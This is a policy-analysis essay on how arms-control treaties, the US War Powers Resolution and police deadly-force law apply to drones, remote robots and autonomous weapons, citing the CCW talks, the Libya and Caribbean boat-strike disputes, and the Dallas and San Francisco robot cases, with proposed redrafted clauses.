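In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then offered a slower version (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The Review Conference, which the convention's members hold about every five years, ended on November 21 with a weaker outcome than either proposal.

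| Mandate | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states' proposal | Negotiate a draft protocol over 25 days | 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | Negotiate a draft protocol over 15 days a year | 2028 |
| Mandate adopted | "Elaborate" an instrument, binding or not | 2028 |

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will draft the text before states decide whether it should be binding. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law was enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

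The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The president's view has some merit, because the new mandate covers the instrument itself and the previous one covered only elements of it. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, conceded that "Diplomats are very slow" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules by the end of 2026.

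### Updating a rule that needs everyone's consent

Members of the convention decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision that the other 127 support. If they fail to agree, the general law of war continues to apply without a specific rule, which is the outcome Russia says it wants. Supporters of a treaty have to persuade every member by 2028, so opponents only have to withhold agreement until then. *Lowest Common Denominator* (Geith, 2026) found that steady opposition from great powers and the tendency of weaker states to form coalitions hinder the exchange of concessions that consensus bargaining normally produces.

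Updating the rule would raise the same difficulty. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's computing threshold and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive, but amending a protocol under the convention would in practice require consensus again among the states that have joined it. The amendment would bind only the states that accepted it. Drafters should therefore assume that the first text will never be amended. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has never needed much updating, partly because it defines the banned weapons by their effect on eyesight. A limit of two hours or five square kilometres would become outdated much sooner.

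The treaty could put its numerical limits on time and area in a technical annex that a two-thirds majority could change, and dissenting states could opt out. The convention's members would first have to accept that procedure by consensus. Alternatively, the treaty could require each commander to record a time limit and an area for every mission, so that the duty stays the same while the figures change. That would be easier to agree on, but it would let each army set its own limits, and armies benefit from generous ones.

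Consensus would also protect a good rule once it was in force, because a government that wanted to loosen it would need everyone else's agreement. That government could still withdraw, as five European countries chose to do with the landmine treaty.

Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, where a majority can adopt a treaty. On October 29, 2026, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, so enough countries would probably take part to start negotiations. South Africa, India and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks between forums. A separate treaty could include its own procedure for updates, but Russia and the United States would probably not join, as they did not when other governments banned landmines.

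## War powers and police force when no soldier or officer is at risk

The law of war limits how an army attacks, but it leaves each country to decide who may order the fighting. In the United States, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits how long a president may keep forces in a conflict without permission from Congress. A separate body of law limits when American police may kill. Lawmakers and judges developed both when using force usually endangered the people who used it, and a drone or robot sent in their place removes that danger. Two administrations have argued that a president is freer to continue an attack if Americans face little danger. A police officer who is in no danger, however, has less justification for killing.

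### The 60-day clock

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Richard Nixon's veto in the wake of the Vietnam War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025). A president who sends forces into actual or imminent "hostilities" without prior approval must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then end the operation within 60 days unless Congress declares war or specifically authorizes it. Under the U.S. Code, the 60 days run from the date the report was submitted or the date it was due, whichever is earlier, so a president cannot extend the deadline by failing to report.

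If Congress does nothing before the clock runs out, the fighting has to stop. Without the clock, Congress would have to pass a resolution ordering the president to stop, and the president could veto it, so opponents would need two thirds of both houses. The Resolution originally let the two houses order a withdrawal without the president's signature, but lawyers have widely regarded that procedure as unconstitutional since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, as Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* notes.

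Much therefore depends on the word "hostilities", which the Resolution does not define. The House committee that drafted the text reported that it chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because the word was somewhat broader and included a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. In 1975 lawyers for the State and Defense Departments offered a narrower meaning, in which American units are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". Neither definition mentions a technology, but an exchange of fire requires an enemy who can shoot back, and people under attack from a distant drone usually can't.

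### Harold Koh's argument on Libya

In March 2011 the United States joined an air campaign against the Libyan government, and in early April it handed command to NATO. American forces continued to refuel aircraft, supply intelligence and carry out some strikes, including some by Predator drones, which crews fly by remote control. By the end of the sixtieth day, May 20, Congress had not voted to authorize American participation.

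Testifying to a Senate committee in June, the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities for the purpose of the clock. He relied on four features of it:

- The mission was limited, because American forces were supporting NATO under a United Nations resolution.
- American forces had suffered no casualties and faced little danger.
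- The conflict was unlikely to escalate, because there were no American ground troops in it.
- The military means were modest compared with earlier air wars such as Kosovo.

Koh said that he might have reached a different conclusion if any of the four factors had been missing. He also argued that the text, which applies the clock when a president introduces forces "into hostilities", suggests that Congress was mainly worried about danger to American troops and about wars it could not get them out of. That is a reasonable account of what Congress learned from Vietnam.

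The history he cited gives his argument less support. In 1983 the Reagan administration denied that marines in Lebanon were in hostilities, although four had died in attacks on their positions. It did not acknowledge hostilities in Grenada either, where nearly twenty Americans died. He was now citing the lack of danger to American troops as a reason not to start the clock, although actual danger had not been enough to start it in 1983.

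Senator John Kerry, who chaired the committee, supported Koh, saying that no American was being shot at. Richard Lugar, its senior Republican, replied that if anyone had given al-Qaeda the same kind of help, the United States would have considered them to be taking part in hostilities. Senator Bob Corker said the reasoning could excuse dropping a nuclear bomb on Libya, according to Government Executive's *Senators, administration clash over Libya operations* (2011). This was unfair to Koh, because a nuclear bomb is not a modest means and would fail his fourth test. The objection would apply to an argument that relied only on the safety of American forces.

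The committee approved a text declaring that the Libyan operations, including drone strikes, were hostilities, but the text never became law. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, had also disagreed with the position Koh defended.

### The boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, American forces began killing people on boats in the Caribbean that the administration said were smuggling drugs. The White House reported the first strike to Congress on September 4, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day period would end on November 3. By November 2 the military had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people.

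The Daily Herald reported that, as the deadline approached, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes could continue without their approval. The fullest public account of the reasoning comes from an unnamed senior official, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*, who said that the Resolution applies to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". Most of the strikes came from unmanned aircraft launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American.

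Koh's four tests show how much narrower the basis had become.

| Koh's test | Libya in 2011 | Boat strikes in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited mission | Support for NATO under a United Nations resolution | An American campaign on the president's own authority |
| Little danger to American forces | No ground troops and no casualties | Boat crews too far away to do any harm |
| Little risk of escalation | No ground troops | Possible military action against Venezuela at the same time |
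| Limited means | Mostly refuelling and intelligence, with limited strikes | Lethal strikes as the main activity |

Only the second test clearly fits the boats. Corker's objection is much stronger here, because a bomb of any size would satisfy a rule that depends only on whether the enemy can hit back.

Just Security adds that Congress passed the Resolution while trying to stop Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, so its members probably did not mean to exclude air strikes. Presidents of both parties had also reported low-risk attacks as hostilities, including Bill Clinton after missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 and Trump himself after strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. These reports are weaker evidence than the bombing of Cambodia, because a president may report an attack out of caution without conceding that the Resolution's time limit has started.

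The administration also maintained that the United States was in an armed conflict with the smugglers. Koh had taken a similar position on Libya in a written answer to Lugar, where he accepted that American forces were in an armed conflict under international law (Koh, 2011, *Questions for the Record*). But nobody doubted that there was a war in Libya. The claim matters more for the boats, because without it the people on board are criminal suspects whom the Coast Guard would normally try to arrest. The administration thus used a broad idea of conflict to justify killing them with unmanned aircraft under the president's power, and a narrow one to avoid the time limit on that power.

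### Where the dispute stands

The strikes have continued for more than a year past the deadline. By December 1, 2026, they had destroyed at least 81 vessels and killed at least 249 people (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026, *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*). About three quarters of those deaths came after the 60 days ran out. The most recent strike, on November 30, killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

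A Senate resolution to block the strikes failed in 2025. Four senior House Democrats introduced another on the campaign's first anniversary (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution*, 2026), and the House has apparently not voted on it. Congress acted more firmly on the war with Iran, where American forces faced an enemy that could strike back. Both chambers had voted against that war by late June (Zengerle, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, 2026). The danger to Americans may help explain the difference, but the Iran war was also a far larger operation.

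The Iran war led to another dispute over the word "hostilities". The White House told Congress on May 1 that hostilities had "terminated" with a ceasefire on April 7, so the 60-day clock had stopped. Just Security replied that American military operations had continued despite a partial ceasefire. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, describes two other ways to avoid the deadline. A president can treat each attack on the same enemy as a separate event with its own 60 days, or claim that the forces were already in the area and so were never "introduced" into hostilities.

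The public still can't read the government's main legal opinion on the boat strikes, a Justice Department memo dated September 5, 2025. Three civil liberties groups sued to obtain it. In *Opinion & Order*, Judge Paul Engelmayer (2026) recounts his finding that the government had adopted the memo as its "working law", which normally weakens the case for secrecy. The presidential communications privilege may still protect the memo, unless officials have circulated it too widely. Engelmayer ordered the government to tell him privately who had seen it, and on October 27 he refused to withdraw the order.

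The official's account describes aircraft without crews, not aircraft that choose their own targets, so the boat strikes are evidence about remotely operated weapons. An autonomous weapon would widen the gap. The Resolution's clock applies to the introduction of "United States Armed Forces", and a president who launched a swarm of drones from American soil could argue that no forces had been introduced. The Resolution's drafters assumed that soldiers would be close to the fighting, as the drafters of the American brake standard assumed that a driver would brake by foot.

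A definition could close most of this gap:

> "Hostilities" includes any use of lethal force by the armed forces, or by a weapon they have released, whether or not any American is in danger. Attacks on the same group or country count as a single operation.

The second sentence prevents a president from restarting the clock with each strike. Koh warned in 2011 that a mechanical definition could force an end to small operations that Congress would have been content to continue. Congress could authorize those operations by an ordinary vote, but it acts slowly even when most members agree. The word "lethal" also excludes a cyberattack that shuts down a port without killing anyone. Such a definition could go in the annual defense bill. Bert (2026) argues in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* that Congress could use that bill to end the boat strikes altogether.

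### Why danger matters when police kill

In 1974 a Memphis police officer shot Edward Garner, an unarmed fifteen-year-old who was climbing a fence to escape after stealing ten dollars and a purse in a burglary. Tennessee law let police use any force necessary to arrest a suspect who fled. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have probable cause to believe the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. They must also give a warning if they can.

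One of the Court's reasons was a change in technology. The common-law rule that let officers kill any fleeing felon came from a time when they could do so almost only in a hand-to-hand struggle that put their own lives at risk. Once police carried handguns, the unchanged rule let them kill much more easily, from a safe distance. The Court restricted it about a century later.

*Graham v. Connor* (1989) sets the general test for all police force. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, hurried out of a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, because the queue for orange juice was too long. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was riding in, and Graham suffered a broken foot during the encounter. The Court held that force must be objectively reasonable from the perspective of "a reasonable officer on the scene". Judges consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the suspect was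 resisting or fleeing, and whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to officers or others. They also allow for officers having to make split-second decisions.

Suppose a man with a knife is alone in an apartment, and police send in a robot with a gun while they wait outside. If he ran at an officer, the officer could probably shoot him, but when he runs at the robot, there is nobody to defend and the operator does not have to decide in a split second. The department cannot sensibly argue that the robot may shoot because an officer in the same spot could have. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about a pistol wired to a garage door.

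The existing rule on deadly force by police extends to machines fairly well, because it permits killing only when a person is in danger. A robot that removes the danger therefore removes part of the legal justification. *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) strengthens this point, because the Supreme Court held that judges must consider all the circumstances, not only the moment when the officer felt threatened. If an operator spent an hour watching a man who could hurt nobody, a court would have to consider that hour.

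The rules on police force have two weak points when no officer is at risk. First, *Garner* lets police kill an escaping suspect if they have probable cause to believe that he has seriously injured someone and there is no other way to stop him, even if no officer is in danger at that moment. A drone makes such a killing easier, but it can also follow the suspect until officers arrive, which makes the killing harder to justify as necessary. Second, police can cite the danger officers would have faced if they had gone in instead of the robot.

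Both tests also assume that an officer perceives the threat. A person who steers a robot and watches through its camera probably meets that requirement, even from two streets away. If the robot decided to fire, no officer would have formed a belief about the person it shot. Neither *Garner* nor *Graham* settles whether a court should then examine what the officers believed when they sent the robot in, perhaps an hour earlier, or find that nobody had the necessary belief.

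### The Dallas robot

On the night of July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas, then took cover inside a college building. During hours of negotiation with police, he said he wanted to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs. Police then fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated the charge. It was apparently the first time American police had used a robot to kill someone.

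Officers decided to kill Johnson, steered the robot by remote control throughout, and set off the explosive. This could be lawful without a rule that mentioned robots, because a rule on deadly force covers an explosive carried by a robot just as it covers a rifle.

The police had a strong case under the *Garner* test, since Johnson had just killed five people and was still armed. It is harder to say whether they needed to kill him then. The police chief, David Brown, said that other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger. He was comparing the robot with sending officers in to rush Johnson, and left out the option of waiting. Waiting might have carried little risk if Johnson was trapped, or a great deal if the bombs were real. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers, so no criminal trial tested the argument.

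### San Francisco's vote and local rules

A 2021 California law required police departments to get approval from local elected officials for certain military equipment, including robots. San Francisco's supervisors therefore had to consider a use of robots that Dallas had improvised overnight. On November 29, 2022, they voted 8 to 3 to approve an equipment policy. In the department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the chief of police called lethal robots a last resort for extreme circumstances. Lauer (2022) reported that the policy concerned remote-controlled robots armed with explosives. Only a few senior officers could authorize their use, and only if other tactics had failed or could not work.

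The vote caused an outcry, and a week later the supervisors banned the use of robots for deadly force. The Associated Press's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) reports that they also sent the question back to a committee and could still allow such use in limited cases. The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* argues that robots make lethal force more likely because they let officers kill impersonally and at a distance. That is plausible, but an officer who is safe also has less reason to panic and more time to negotiate. One killing in Dallas is too little evidence to show which effect is larger.

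San Francisco's reversal had one clear advantage over a silent rule because elected officials had to vote on the question in public. But the state law behind the vote lists vehicles that are "unmanned" and "remotely piloted", and a robot that steers itself is not remotely piloted. A city that bought one could argue that it needed no approval, unless local officials had added such robots to the list.

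North Dakota's 2015 law barred police from arming drones with lethal weapons, but not with devices such as stun guns and pepper spray. The ban applied only to aircraft, so it would not have covered a wheeled robot like the one in Dallas.

### Redrafting a police clause

Many American police rules contain a clause much like this one, which is close to the wording of California's penal code:

> An officer may use deadly force if the officer reasonably believes it is necessary to defend the officer or another person against an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

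A technology-neutral redraft could keep the test but make clear who must apply it and when:

> The police may use deadly force, by any means, only while an officer who is observing the person reasonably believes it is necessary to defend someone against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A threat to equipment is not enough.

A technology-specific redraft would leave the original clause in place and add a second one, modelled on what San Francisco first approved:

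> An officer may use a remotely controlled ground robot to apply deadly force only if the chief of police approves and other tactics have failed or could not succeed.

| Situation | Original clause | Neutral redraft | Original plus specific clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator steers a bomb robot towards a man who is shooting into a crowd | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the chief approves and nothing else would work |
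| A man alone in a locked room attacks a robot with an axe | Probably not allowed, though police may say that officers would be next | Not allowed | Unclear, because the new clause does not mention a threat |
| An operator drops an explosive on a gunman from a drone | Allowed if the threat is imminent | Allowed if the threat is imminent | The new clause does not apply, because the drone flies |
| An armed drone chooses whom to shoot | Unclear, because the officer's belief came earlier | Not allowed, unless an officer is watching that person and sees the threat | The new clause does not apply, and the original is unclear |

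The neutral redraft binds the police as a whole, so it still applies when no officer pulls a trigger. It covers both remotely operated and autonomous machines. The operator of a bomb robot can meet the requirement by watching through the robot's camera, but a department that releases an autonomous weapon must have an officer watching each person it might shoot, which leaves little reason to buy one.

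The rule omits several things that matter more for robots than for officers with pistols. It doesn't require a senior officer's approval, although there is usually time to ask for it when a robot is used. It gives no guidance on a lost radio link or a blurred picture, or on whether a pound of explosive is acceptable in an apartment block. It is also stricter than *Garner*, because it would stop an officer from shooting an escaping murderer who threatened nobody at that moment. A drafter who wanted to allow that would have to add an exception.

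The specific clause adds a requirement for the chief's approval, which an inspector can easily check. But it doesn't cover any machine that flies or steers itself. It might also weaken the original rule, because a lawyer could argue that the chief's approval replaces the requirement of an imminent threat. A city that adopts such a clause should state in it that the ordinary test still applies.

Neither redraft makes the police use the main advantage of a robot, which is that they can afford to wait. One more sentence in the neutral version would do so:

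> If officers can wait without endangering anyone, they must wait.

The Dallas police would then have had to show that waiting was dangerous, and their best evidence would have been Johnson's claim about the bombs.
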